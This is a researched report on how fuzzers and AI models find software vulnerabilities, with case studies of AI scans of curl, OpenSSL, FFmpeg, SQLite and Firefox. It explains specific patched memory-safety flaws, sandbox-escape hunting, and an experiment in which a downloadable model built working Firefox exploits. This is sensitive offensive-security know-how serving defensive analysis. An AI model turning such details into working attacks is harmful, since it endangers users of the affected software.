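In a hypothetical case from Böhme and Falk, Google raises the number of machines that fuzz its software from 25,000 to 2.5 million, finds five new critical flaws in a month, and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would need about 250 million machines to find another five in a month. With five million machines, the expected number of flaws found is 5 × log 2 / log 100, or about 0.75. Böhme and Falk put the attacker's chance of finding one at about 15 per cent or less, which seems to leave out the factor of five. Fixing the flaws found by a large search protects users quite well, provided that attackers use the same method and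 cannot run it on far more machines.

In Wireshark, 64 machines reached no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. In libxml2, a library that reads XML files, the fuzzer suddenly began to reach more code than the trend implied. Böhme and Falk extended those runs to three months and found two separate phases of steady growth. Anyone who had stopped fuzzing during the first phase would have had no warning of the second.

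All of this, like the c/t law, assumes a fixed search method. Cornelius Aschermann, a fuzzing researcher, pointed out to Böhme and Falk that a fuzzer given the grammar of its input can reach more code with much less computing. Other practitioners agreed that better methods would help more than extra machines.

### Estimating the total from overlap

A project that has no list of known flaws can use one search to estimate how much another missed. Biologists use the same idea, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later take a second catch. If a tenth of the second catch has marks, they infer that they marked about a tenth of all the fish.

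For software, suppose one search finds n₁ flaws, a second finds n₂, and m are common to both. The estimate of the total, N, follows in three steps:

1. The second search found m of the n₁ flaws from the first, so its detection rate for those flaws is m / n₁.
2. If it has the same detection rate for all flaws, then n₂ = N × m / n₁.
3. Rearranging gives N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

If the first search finds 40 flaws, the second finds 30, and 12 are common to both, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12, or 100. The two searches have found 58 different flaws (40 + 30 − 12), so an estimated 42 remain unfound. With so few flaws in common, chance can change the estimate a lot. An overlap of eight would have given a total of 150, and 16 would have given 75.

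Planting flaws is a special case in which the organisers make the first "catch" themselves. In DARPA's final, n₁ (the planted flaws) is 70, n₂ (all the flaws found) is 72 and m (the planted flaws found) is 54, so the estimated total is 93. Subtracting the 70 planted flaws gives the same 23 natural ones as before, and the estimate fails for the same reason, because the planted flaws were easier to find than the rest.

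An estimate based on the overlap between two ordinary searches can be too low, because the flaws that are easy for one searcher are usually easy for the other. Suppose a program has 100 easy flaws and 100 hard ones, and each search has an 80 per cent chance of finding each easy flaw and a 10 per cent chance of finding each hard one. On average, each search finds 80 easy flaws and ten hard ones, and 64 easy flaws and one hard one are found by both. The estimated total is 90 × 90 / 65, or about 125. Since the two searches have found 115 different flaws, the project would conclude that about ten were left, when there were 85.

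The error is worse if neither search can detect some kinds of flaw at all. If the program also had 100 logic flaws that neither search could detect, n₁, n₂ and m would stay the same, and so would the estimate. The formula estimates only the number of flaws that this kind of search can find.

The estimate is almost useless in the c/t model, where difficulty varies far more widely. Using the figures from the earlier example, suppose two teams each spend one team-year on the program after year 1. Each finds 30 flaws, with about 12 in common, so they would estimate a total of about 72 when 570 remain. After year 16, each finds 2.6 flaws on average, with 0.15 in common, so they would estimate 46 when about 450 remain.

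The estimate can also be too high. If one team mostly fuzzes for memory errors and the other mostly reads the code for logic flaws, they will find few flaws in common even if each finds nearly everything of its kind. Two teams that divide the files between them will find none in common. The best a project can do is search the same code with methods that are as different as possible and check the overlap separately for each type of flaw. The second search must also use the code from before anyone fixed the flaws the first one found, because fixed flaws can't be found again.

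### How often two people find the same flaw

Researchers have measured this overlap, mostly to inform the debate over whether governments should keep vulnerabilities secret. Two studies from 2017 give very different rates.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted cases in which two parties reported the same flaw to the software's developers. Of the 2,679 vulnerabilities they collected, nearly all rated high or critical, 340 (12.7 per cent) had at least one duplicate report. The rate was 10.8 per cent for Chrome, 14.0 per cent for Firefox and 21.9 per cent for Android, but only 3.5 per cent for OpenSSL.

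These figures come from a revised version of the study. The first version used Chrome's own "duplicate" labels, some of which marked repeated reports from the same person or from Google's automatic fuzzing system. Correcting this lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points.

The OpenSSL rate is unreliable because it is based on only two duplicates among 57 flaws. Heartbleed is not counted as a duplicate, even though two groups found it within days of each other, because the project's records credit only one finder. A person connected with OpenSSL told the researchers that the project might fix a flaw within seven days of the first report. That leaves little time for a second report, and few people report a flaw that already has a public fix.

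In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied 207 vulnerabilities that a private group had found and built attacks for between 2002 and 2016. They measured the share of the group's secret flaws that other people independently found and made public within a given period. The median was 5.7 per cent for one-year periods, but the share was 40 per cent over the whole 14 years.

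| | Herr and colleagues | Ablon |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the flaws | Reports to developers | A private group's secret stock |
| What counts as rediscovery | Another party reports the flaw | Someone else finds it and it becomes public |
| Rate after 90 days | 9.5% (Chrome), 20.2% (Android) | 0.87% |
| Rate after a year | 10.2% (Chrome), 21.9% (Android) | 5.7% |

The difference is largest at 90 days, when Chrome's rate is about 11 times RAND's. Herr and colleagues attribute the gap largely to differences in the two studies' questions and methods, including which flaws they covered. Many people who report flaws to developers use common tools and look in the same popular places. RAND's group wanted flaws that would stay useful for attacks, so it may have looked for less obvious ones. About 60 per cent of RAND's flaws were also in closed-source software, mainly Microsoft's, whereas all the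 programs in the other study are largely open source.

The two studies also count different events. RAND's data counts a second discovery only if the flaw becomes public. If a foreign intelligence agency found one of the 207 flaws and kept it secret, that discovery is not counted. In the other study, both finders have to tell the developers, and the count effectively stops when a fix comes out. Both rates therefore underestimate how often any two parties find the same flaw.

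RAND's yearly rate of 5.7 per cent also depends on the researchers' choice to count at fixed dates. At the end of each period, they removed the flaws that had become public, while the group kept adding new ones. A flaw found in November had only a few weeks to become public before the yearly count in December. When the researchers instead followed each flaw from the day of its discovery, a quarter became public within 18 months, and the average life was 6.9 years. Some of those became public in ways other than independent discovery, but this still suggests that a newly found flaw has a greater than 5.7 per cent chance of becoming public in its first year.

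Ablon concludes that low rates of rediscovery could mean either that vulnerabilities are dense or that they are hard to find. The capture-recapture formula shows why the rate alone cannot distinguish between the two. Suppose two teams independently detect 5 per cent of a program's flaws each. Each team would find about one flaw if the program had 20 and about 100 if it had 2,000, but in both cases it would find about 5 per cent of the flaws the other team found. To estimate the total, researchers need to know how many flaws each party found as well as how many they shared, and neither study was designed to provide those counts.

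The data on repeated duplicates are more informative about difficulty, because they show that some flaws were much more likely than others to be found again. One flaw had 11 duplicates. If every Chrome flaw had the same chance of drawing another report, about 6 per cent of those with one duplicate would have had a second, but the actual share was about 20 per cent. Equal chances would give roughly 7 per cent for Firefox and 12 per cent for Android, but the actual share was about 30 per cent for both.

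This could be partly because developers took longer to fix some flaws, which left more time for duplicate reports. Some reports were also not fully independent, since researchers follow one another's work and look where others have recently succeeded. But the pattern is what we would expect if some flaws are much harder to find than others. It is some evidence against the idea Alexopoulos and colleagues drew from vulnerability lifetimes, that all the flaws in a project are about equally hard to find.

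### When everyone has the same tool

Duplicate reports are weaker evidence that few flaws remain when the finders use the same tool. Suppose a program has 200 flaws, an AI model can detect 60 of them, and each run finds a random half of those 60. Two researchers who run the model separately will find 30 flaws each, with 15 in common, and the capture-recapture estimate of the program's total will be 60. Further runs would eventually produce only duplicates, while the other 140 flaws remained in the code. A maintainer who sees many duplicate AI reports therefore needs to know whether they come from one model or from several unrelated methods.

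During DARPA's final, the maintainers of one of the C projects found and patched an unplanted flaw in parallel with the competing systems. That is one rediscovery among 18 unplanted flaws, or about 6 per cent, but a single case is not enough to estimate a rate.

When Herr and colleagues counted duplicate discoveries in Chrome, they included flaws that both Google's fuzzing system and an outside researcher had found, even if the outsider had used a similar fuzzer, because attackers can use fuzzers too. The same reasoning applies to AI models that anyone can rent. If two researchers have found a flaw with such a model, an attacker can probably find it too, so the maintainers should fix it quickly, even though the duplicate is weak evidence of what the model has missed.

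## AI scans of heavily audited and tested libraries

The curl maintainers publish who reported each vulnerability and which versions it affects. Readers can use these records to see what each new AI tool found in code that earlier tools had already searched, and to check whether an area reported as clean after an AI scan contained vulnerabilities that were found later.

### curl before Mythos

In 2016, curl's developers were running the static analyser clang-analyzer every day, and it had not found a problem in a long time, according to Stenberg (2016) in *curl security audit*. He still felt that they might be missing something and asked for an outside audit. Five specialists from the security firm Cure53 spent 20 days on the code and reported 23 issues. Security Affairs' *curl flaws* lists four high-severity and four medium-severity vulnerabilities among them.

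AI tools had similar results nine years later. From the second half of 2025, curl's team scanned its code with OpenAI's Codex Security and with tools from AISLE and ZeroPath, two companies that sell AI code scanning. The scans led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* puts the number of CVEs among them at "probably a dozen or more", so perhaps one in twenty fixed a confirmed vulnerability. AISLE (2026) counts 29 valid findings and five CVEs from the company's first round of scans, in autumn 2025.

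The project received so many worthless AI reports from other people that it ended its paid bug bounty in January 2026. According to AISLE, the project began using AISLE's tool itself a month later.

### The Mythos scan of May 2026

Anthropic had offered open-source projects access to Mythos through the Linux Foundation, an industry body. Stenberg signed up but never received access, and someone who already had it scanned curl for him on 6 May. He posted the full report, *mythos scan of curl 2026-05-06*, under his username (bagder, 2026).

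According to the report, the AI read about 55 files line by line, covering 64,000 of the 178,000 lines in scope (36 per cent), and searched the whole library for risky patterns. Because curl is so heavily tested, the AI assumed that flaws were unlikely in the busiest code, which handles ordinary web transfers, encryption and the reading of web addresses. It gave priority to code changed in the last 90 days, rarely used protocols, error handling, code for unusual platforms and interactions between features.

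A suspected flaw had to pass five checks before it counted as a finding:

1. The dangerous value comes from the network, a file or the user.
2. No earlier check in the program stops it.
3. The type of the variable does not rule it out.
4. A normal build of curl contains the code and can reach it.
5. The report can state a concrete consequence, such as how many bytes curl writes past the end of which buffer.

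The first phase looked for memory-safety flaws and found none. The report attributes this to defences that curl's developers have built in. Buffers that grow as data arrives have a maximum size. The function that reads numbers from text requires the programmer to state the largest acceptable value, so a hostile server cannot supply a huge length that later overflows. Curl also limits the size of replies in each protocol, and the compiler checks the templates used to print text.

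All five claimed vulnerabilities came from a different approach. In the second phase, the AI sorted curl's 188 past CVEs into eight recurring types of mistake and looked for the same mistakes elsewhere. The third phase extended this search. Three of the five concerned earlier fixes that the report described as incomplete. For example, in 2023 the developers added a check that two SSH transfers use the same key before they share a connection. According to the report, both values it compares are always empty by then, so the check always passes. Another 2023 fix protected a shared list from simultaneous changes in only one of the five places that use it.

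curl's security team confirmed one of the five, with low severity. It judged that three described limits already stated in curl's documentation and that the fourth was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not claim were vulnerabilities, with hardly any false alarms. Its own summary isn't fully consistent, though. It says that none of the five findings involves memory corruption, but one of them describes two threads freeing the same piece of memory.

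Stenberg had expected a long list. He concluded that the hype around Mythos was "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that it found more problems, or more advanced ones, than earlier tools. He cautioned that this was a single project and that Mythos might do much better on others. He also said that comparing totals was not quite fair, because the earlier AI tools had more and easier bugs to find. He still considers AI tools in general far better than traditional analysers, and expects that any project that hasn't used them yet will find a huge number of flaws when it does.

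### Whether curl had run out of flaws

One explanation for why Mythos found few vulnerabilities in curl is that few remained. According to Stenberg's (2026) *curl up 2026 summary*, many people responded to the result by saying that curl is one of the most reviewed and fuzzed programs in existence. etn.se's *Enklare AI-verktyg hittar samma buggar som Mythos* suggests that AI scans in the previous months had left few vulnerabilities for Mythos to find.

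New findings soon undermined that explanation. Stenberg told the Swedish site that people would now want to prove him wrong by running even more AI on curl, which suited him. Halfway to the next release, people using AI had found eleven confirmed vulnerabilities, none of them with Mythos, according to Security.NL's *Curl patcht bij komende release recordaantal door AI gevonden kwetsbaarheden*. The 24 June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities. The previous record was 11, set after the Cure53 audit (Security.NL's *Curl patcht recordaantal kwetsbaarheden, waaronder 25 jaar oud lek*). Fourteen of the 18 were low severity and four were medium (Xakep's *В curl исправили уязвимость 25-летней давности* (2026)).

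The scan report includes a log of the areas it found clean, so some of its misses are visible.

| Part of curl | Mythos report, May 2026 | Flaw fixed later |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse of encrypted connections | One setting not compared, all others covered | curl reused a connection after the application had changed its certificate or key (June) |
| SASL, a login method | Clean | curl could free the same memory twice (June) |
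| HTTP/2, a newer version of the web's protocol | Clean, apart from a small leak | Use-after-free of high severity (October) |

The reuse flaw dated from 2001, and AISLE's tool found it within weeks of the Mythos scan, which had examined the same comparison of settings. The HTTP/2 flaw is more worrying because it was the most serious of the year. It affects versions 8.12.0 to 8.22.0, according to Root.cz's *Curl má chybu v nahrávání dat přes HTTP/2*, so it was in the code in May. The log even contains a note that curl clears its pointers to a transfer's record before freeing the record, the kind of step that went wrong in this flaw.

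The assumption about well-tested code was also partly wrong. In August, AISLE's tool found several vulnerabilities in the encryption code, which the Mythos scan had rated unlikely to contain any. Such an assumption saves effort, but if it leads the AI to search that code less, the AI can miss vulnerabilities there and make the assumption look correct.

Between May and mid-October, curl's total rose by at least 49 vulnerabilities. If nearly all of them were already present in May, the Mythos scan found about 2 per cent of the flaws now known to have been there at the time. That is low even for a first scan, although dozens of researchers using many tools needed five months to find the rest.

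### An empty list and 29 reports

On 24 August 2026, Stenberg wrote that only three CVEs were pending for curl's next release. Mythos, Codex Security and ZeroPath were finding nothing new. AISLE then ran its system on the same code and sent 29 reports within a day. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026), written by one of AISLE's founders, says that curl's team accepted six as low-severity vulnerabilities. By AISLE's account, one of the other 23 was a false alarm and the rest were ordinary bugs.

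Curl is a real example of the problem described earlier, in which repeated runs of one tool stop finding new flaws while others remain. Three separate AI tools had reached that point at once, so even their agreement was weak evidence that curl had no flaws left.

AISLE presents the result as a win over Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The evidence that the flaws are real is good, because Stenberg had published the empty lists beforehand and curl's team, not AISLE, judged the reports. The comparison of tools is less clear, because nobody has published how much computing each one used. AISLE also says its system can work with any maker's model, so the difference may come from the harness, the software that assigns code for the model to search and checks what it reports.

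AISLE then carried out curl's fifth external audit and found 18 of the 22 vulnerabilities that curl fixed on 14 October. That brought its total to 35 in about a year, more than any other group or person has found in curl, according to Stenberg's *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026).

| AISLE's search | CVEs in curl |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 5 |
| Spring 2026 | 6 |
| Late August 2026 | 6 |
| Audit, fixed in October 2026 | 18 |

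Each round found more flaws than the one before, although with a fixed method and equal effort it should have found fewer. AISLE must therefore have put in more effort, used a better method, or both. The company says it made important improvements to its product in late summer.

Ten days after the release, curl already had thirteen more confirmed vulnerabilities, and about ten new reports were arriving each day, according to Stenberg's weekly report of 24 October. The maintainers could no longer keep up, so from 26 October they asked researchers to submit low- and medium-severity flaws publicly, so that outsiders could help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that more than 90 per cent of submissions in recent years fell below high severity.

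Anthropic's scanning service, OSS Scanner, sent curl its 45 reports on 5 November. It had rated 44 of them low severity and one medium. Curl's team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, which was a smaller share than the year's average for vulnerability reports. But another 80 per cent described real bugs with no security effect, compared with an average of about 43 per cent earlier in the year, so the tool usually found a real bug but wrongly reported it as a vulnerability. Stenberg says that no user had ever run into most of these problems, and that he may withdraw from the service if its findings remain so trivial.

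As far as Stenberg knows, Anthropic does not officially say which model the service uses, so the five flaws cannot be compared with the single one from May to measure progress between models. They show that Anthropic's tools could still find flaws in curl after August's empty list, unless all five were added to the code since then.

### OpenSSL

On 27 January 2026, OpenSSL published 12 vulnerabilities, and AISLE says its system found all of them. An outside researcher also reported one, 33 days after AISLE did. AISLE sells the service it is making this claim about, but OpenSSL's developers decide which reports get a CVE and how severe each flaw is, and they are known for rejecting many reports. They rated one of the 12 vulnerabilities high severity, one moderate and ten low. AISLE had also reported three of the four vulnerabilities with CVE-2025 identifiers that OpenSSL had announced before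 that date.

Three of the flaws dated from between 1998 and 2000. One predated OpenSSL, which inherited it from SSLeay, the 1990s program it is based on. All three were in the code during the reviews that followed Heartbleed.

If OpenSSL flaws followed the exponential curve with the average lifetime of 7.1 years from the 11-project study, only about 3 per cent would last 25 years (e^(−25/7.1)), so we would expect fewer than one among 12. Part of the difference is unavoidable because OpenSSL was little more than twenty years old when the researchers collected their data. The rest suggests that AISLE's system detects flaws that people and fuzzers missed for decades, and that a study of already discovered flaws could not have included.

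Many of the 12 are familiar memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer, treating one type of data as another, or following a null pointer and crashing. Several are in code that reads file formats for stored keys or signed messages. Another is a logic flaw in OpenSSL's OCB encryption mode that could leave the last few bytes of a message unencrypted and unprotected against changes. This flaw doesn't cause a crash, so ordinary fuzzing would miss it, and a test that encrypts and then decrypts a message could still return the right text.

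According to AISLE, the AI does the searching, while people choose which programs it searches and improve the system. The OpenSSL result shows what the system can find, but not how efficiently, because a list of accepted CVEs doesn't include how much computing the search took or how many of the system's reports were wrong.

### A value that fuzzers seldom reach

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of why years of fuzzing can miss a flaw. It describes a flaw that Anthropic's model found in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to read and convert video. The flaw is in the code for H.264, one of the most common video formats. Researchers have fuzzed FFmpeg extensively, and some have written whole papers about how to do it.

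An H.264 frame consists of small square blocks, grouped into one or more slices. FFmpeg keeps a table that records which slice each block belongs to. In simplified form, the code does this:

```c
uint16_t owner[BLOCKS];            /* slice number for each block */
memset(owner, -1, sizeof(owner));  /* marks every block "no slice yet" */
int slice = 0;                     /* counts slices, with no limit */
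```

Each entry in the table is a 16-bit number from 0 to 65,535. Filling the table with −1 sets every entry to 65,535, which marks a block that no slice owns yet. The slice counter has 32 bits and can go much higher. Ordinary video has a handful of slices per frame, so its slice numbers never reach 65,535. But if a frame has 65,536 slices, the last one has the number 65,535. FFmpeg then treats a neighbouring position that does not exist as part of the same slice, and writes outside its memory.

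A fuzzer is unlikely to find this bug. Modern fuzzers keep an input and mutate it further when it reaches code that earlier inputs did not. A frame with 2,000 slices runs the same code as a frame with 20, so the fuzzer doesn't favor inputs with more slices and would reach 65,536 only by luck. A reader of the code only has to notice that the counter can exceed the largest value the table can store, and that one of the table's values already has another meaning.

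The marker value dates from 2003 and was harmless until 2010, when developers reorganised the code around it. Flaws in FFmpeg last 3.0 years on average, so by the same calculation as for OpenSSL, about one in 200 would last 16 years. Carlini and colleagues do not consider the flaw critical and think it would be hard to use in a working attack.

Anthropic's team found this flaw and several others in FFmpeg with several hundred runs, at a total cost of about $10,000. In each run, the model could read the source code, run the program and test possible flaws. The files had first been ranked by how likely they were to contain flaws, and each run started from a different one. A memory checker confirmed the crashes, which is why the team reports no false alarms. This account comes from Anthropic, which makes the model, but FFmpeg's developers fixed this flaw and three of the others in version 8.1.

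In August 2026, Fort's company announced six more FFmpeg vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, including one that had been in the code for 19 years. Despite heavy fuzzing, FFmpeg evidently still has worse flaws than the mostly minor ones people now find in curl.

### SQLite and wolfSSL

In October 2024, a Google AI agent called Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite, a small and exceptionally well-tested database. One function used −1, the value SQLite uses internally to mark a row's built-in identifier, as a position in an array, so it could write to memory just before the array. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw on the day Google reported it, before it reached an official release.

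Google then tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing and failed after 150 hours of processor time. The faulty function is in an optional extension that the standard SQLite fuzzing setup did not enable. Big Sleep had started from a list of recent code changes and looked for similar problems that those changes had not fixed, much as the Mythos scan later used curl's old CVEs.

In July 2025, Google announced that Big Sleep had helped it find a second flaw in SQLite, which it believed attackers already knew about. Two flaws in two years is a small number for such a widely used program. The second flaw could corrupt SQLite's memory if a query contained more terms of a certain kind than there were columns available. As in FFmpeg, the code relied on a limit that nothing enforced.

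The wolfSSL case involves two projects, curl and wolfSSL, that rely on each other. wolfSSL is a small encryption library that curl can use in place of OpenSSL. When curl connects to a website, it has to check that the name in the site's certificate matches the address. During the May scan, the AI built curl with each of five encryption libraries and tried seven unusual test certificates on each build. When one build accepted a certificate that the others rejected, the AI looked for the reason.

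When using wolfSSL, curl accepted a certificate whose only name was an asterisk, which matches any site. The standard for such checks forbids this. *mythos scan of curl 2026-05-06* notes that curl applied its strict matching code with OpenSSL but relied on wolfSSL's matching function with wolfSSL. Public certificate authorities do not issue such certificates, so the problem affects only organisations that issue their own. The report recommended changes in both projects and left open whether curl should count it as a vulnerability.

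AISLE's system found a smaller flaw in wolfSSL in 2025. The time the library took to compare two secret values depended on the values, so the timing could leak a little information about a key. The flaw has a severity score of 2.3 (AISLE).

### What remains after heavy auditing

curl's record gives some idea of how the mix of flaws changes. The Mythos report counts about 35 buffer overflows and similar errors among curl's first 188 CVEs, or 19 per cent. AISLE's 12 CVEs from spring and August 2026 include none. Eight are logic flaws, such as choosing another user's password for the same server. At least three involve memory that curl freed too early or twice, and the last concerns the timing of a callback, a function that the application supplies for curl to run. With only 12 flaws, there is about an 8 per cent chance of seeing no overflows even if nothing had changed. AISLE also reported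 an out-of-bounds read that did not receive a CVE. But the change is what one would expect after years of fuzzing and after the developers put limits on every buffer.

Most of the logic flaws occur when one part of the program doesn't use information that another part has. For example, curl keeps using a connection opened with an old certificate after the application has changed it, or a cache returns an earlier answer even though the application has since requested a stricter check. Connection reuse accounts for about 22 of the 188 older CVEs, and differences between encryption libraries account for another 22.

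The flaws that remain in curl are also less severe. In 2016, Cure53's specialists found four high-severity flaws in 20 days. By mid-October 2026, curl's team had given that rating to only one of the year's vulnerabilities, despite a far larger search. The team's standards may have changed since 2016, but earlier reviewers probably removed most of the serious flaws that were easy to find. OpenSSL's list looks similar, with ten of its 12 vulnerabilities rated low.

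Recent code also contains vulnerabilities. The only serious curl flaw of 2026 first appeared in version 8.12.0, released in February 2025, so no audit before 2025 could have found it. Incomplete security fixes are another source. Stenberg reports that whenever curl announces a new set of CVEs, researchers immediately give the fixes to their AI tools and look for a case the developers missed.

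## AI scans of web browsers

Firefox has more than a hundred times as many lines of code as curl, and nearly all of it processes data from websites that may be hostile. Most of the evidence on AI scans of browsers comes from Firefox because Mozilla, which makes it, has published more about its scans than any other browser company.

Before 2026, Mozilla's security team looked for flaws in Firefox every day by fuzzing and reading code. Outside researchers also fuzzed the browser, and a bounty programme paid for the flaws they reported. Mozilla fixed about 20 to 30 security flaws a month throughout 2025, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Older studies had found far more flaws per line in Firefox than in OpenBSD, but the steady rate of fixes gave little indication of how many flaws remained.

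### Mozilla's first scans and its harness

Mozilla had experimented with language models for a few years. In early attempts, it used models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to check high-risk code for flaws, but they produced too many false positives for wide use.

In February 2026, Anthropic used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, to search nearly 6,000 of Firefox's C++ files. It sent Mozilla 112 reports over two weeks. Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs, 22 of them vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Most of the reports therefore identified real bugs, but only about one in five concerned security. Mozilla rated 14 of the 22 vulnerabilities high severity. That is equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*.

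Mozilla then built its own harness on top of its fuzzing system. It works roughly like this:

1. Engineers and automated signals pick out files or functions that seem worth searching.
2. The harness starts many virtual machines and gives the model on each one a single file. The prompt tells the model that this code contains a bug and asks it to find the bug.
3. The model writes a test case, such as a web page, that should trigger the suspected flaw, and runs it.
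4. The harness drops suspicions that no test can reproduce.
5. Further software removes duplicates of known flaws, and engineers then judge each remaining flaw, fix it and ship the fix.

The prompt would be a bad idea without the fourth step, because a model prompted to find a bug will tend to report one even when none exists. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead says in TechRadar's *Mozilla says Anthropic's Mythos Preview and other AI models helped it identify* that there are "almost no false positives" with this step. But it may also discard real flaws that cause no crash or that the model cannot reproduce. The results cover only the files that someone picked.

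Mozilla first used the harness to look for sandbox escapes. Firefox handles web pages in sandboxed processes with few privileges, while a separate parent process can read files and control the browser. An attacker who takes over a page's process still has to break into the parent. To imitate this second stage, Mozilla lets the model rewrite any Firefox code that runs only inside the sandbox, then checks whether the altered process can harm the parent. Fuzzers are known to be bad at finding sandbox escapes.

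### From 20 fixes a month to 423

When Mozilla received early access to Mythos, its engineers could swap the new model into the harness. In April, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos had identified. Mozilla later said that 180 were rated high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

Security fixes rose to between 60 and 70 a month in February and March, then to 423 in April. At the 2025 pace, 423 fixes would have taken about a year and a half.

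| How the flaw came to light | Fixes in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models in Mozilla's harness | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

The three middle rows are approximate because Mozilla says only that 111 fixes split roughly into thirds. On these figures, AI models account for about 345 of the 423 fixes, or 82 per cent. The other 78 alone would exceed the total for any month in 2025. Some of the outside reports probably came from people who used AI.

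Mythos found about twelve times as many vulnerabilities as Opus 4.6, but Mozilla built its harness between the two scans, so the ratio does not isolate the effect of the model. Finding the flaws was only part of the work, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

### Whether there were really 271 flaws

Mozilla's security advisory for Firefox 150 listed 41 CVE entries, while the announcement gave a figure of 271. Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) noted at the time that the announcement also gave no detail about severity. People were already arguing about whether Anthropic had exaggerated what Mythos could do, and the difference between the two counts gave sceptics a reason to doubt the higher one.

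Mozilla explains that it grouped flaws found by its own staff and tools under shared CVE entries. Three of the 41 entries covered 154, 55 and 107 bugs, for a total of 316. This is more than 271 because Mozilla's other methods had found some of the bugs. If each of the remaining 38 entries covers one flaw, Firefox 150 fixed 354 flaws, nearly nine times the number of CVEs.

That answers the objection about the total, but outsiders still can't check which flaws Mythos found, because Mozilla keeps detailed reports private for several months while users update. Mozilla made 12 of the reports public early and says its selection was somewhat arbitrary.

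The grouped entries contain little information about how serious each flaw is. In one from June 2026, for Firefox 152.0.4, Mozilla (2026) reports that some of the bugs showed signs of memory corruption and presumes that an attacker could have exploited some of them with enough effort. A project that required stronger evidence before calling a bug a "vulnerability" would have announced fewer than 271 for the same scan. Even by Mozilla's own scale, the 11 low-rated flaws are far from harming users.

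### What a high rating means

Mozilla rates a flaw high if normal user behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger it. Its engineers usually assess a flaw by its symptoms, such as a use-after-free reported by a memory checker, rather than by trying to build an attack. They assume that any flaw of that kind is exploitable, which leaves more time for fixing flaws and avoids the risk of wrongly dismissing one. The 180 flaws rated high are therefore of dangerous types, but nobody has shown that all of them would work in an attack.

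The 271 flaws could still be serious even though none was rated critical. Mozilla's engineers see no technical difference between high and critical flaws, and reserve "critical" for flaws that are already public or that attackers are already using. In July, for example, Mozilla (2026) gave that rating to two flaws because code for exploiting them had been published. The ratings are easy to misread because the key on Mozilla's advisory pages defines critical flaws by what an attacker could do with them.

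A single high-severity flaw is usually not enough to take over Firefox. An error in the JavaScript engine, for instance, gives an attacker control of only one sandboxed process, and the attacker needs at least one more flaw to escape the sandbox.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which GLM 5.3, an AI model that anyone can download, produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. To attack the most recent versions, the model had to combine an unpublished flaw with one whose fix was public but had not yet reached users. Mozilla fixed the unpublished flaw in Firefox 159 after the researchers reported it. Unless that flaw had been introduced recently, Mozilla's scans had missed it for months.

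Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed, although the researchers spent around $100,000 on them. They don't regard the failure as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a stronger model might succeed.

Severity ratings can also understate the danger. In September, Google fixed a Chrome flaw it had rated medium, although attackers already had a working exploit, according to Help Net Security's *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)* (2026).

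### Why fuzzers had missed these flaws

One of the 12 published flaws concerns tables on web pages. A page can specify how many rows a cell should cover, and Firefox caps the number so that it fits in a 16-bit field, which holds at most 65,535. But a value of zero means that the cell continues to the end of its section of the table. Zero is under the cap, so Firefox accepts it and works out the real height from the number of rows. If the page has added more than 65,535 rows, the result is too big for the field. For example, 65,540 turns into 4, and Firefox then lays out the table with the wrong number.

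Fuzzers missed this for years, probably for the same reason they missed the FFmpeg flaw: a table with 60,000 rows runs much the same code as one with 60. Someone reading the code who knows that zero has a special meaning can see that it avoids the cap.

Another flaw, about 20 years old, was in Firefox's support for XSLT, a language for turning structured data into web pages. XSLT has a function called `key()` that looks up items by name, and Firefox keeps an index of them in memory. The flaw needs one lookup to start inside another:

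1. The first lookup stores the address of its entry in the index.
2. Before it finishes, it sets off a second lookup, which adds another entry.
3. The index has no room left, so Firefox moves it to a larger block of memory and frees the old block.
4. The first lookup resumes and uses its stored address, which now points into freed memory.

Each lookup works correctly on its own. A fuzzer would find the flaw by chance only if it generated valid XSLT, nested one lookup inside another and made the index overflow at that moment.

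The XSLT flaw's age is not very surprising. Flaws in Firefox last 3.7 years on average, and by the same calculation as for OpenSSL and FFmpeg, about one in 220 would last 20 years. That would be about two of the 423 that were fixed.

A third example involves no memory error. Firefox's parent process accepted and decoded wallpaper images from a sandboxed process. An attacker who controlled the sandboxed process could send a malicious image, and any flaw in the image decoder would then give the attacker access to the privileged parent. No such decoder flaw was known, so this was a design weakness rather than a complete way out of the sandbox. Finding this weakness required working out which process should trust which data.

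The model also created conditions that ordinary fuzzing of web pages rarely produces. For one flaw, it intercepted Firefox's address lookups to imitate a malicious DNS server. For another, it altered the colour picker so the test could proceed as if a user had chosen a colour.

### Attacks that a design change blocked

Mozilla also looked at what the model had tried without success. Many of its attempts to escape the sandbox relied on a feature of JavaScript, which Firefox uses in its privileged parent process as well as on web pages. Objects in JavaScript inherit default properties from a shared object called a prototype. If an attacker can change the prototype, every object that inherits from it changes too:

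```js
const request = {};               // has no "trusted" property
Object.prototype.trusted = true;  // attacker alters the shared prototype
request.trusted;                  // now true
```

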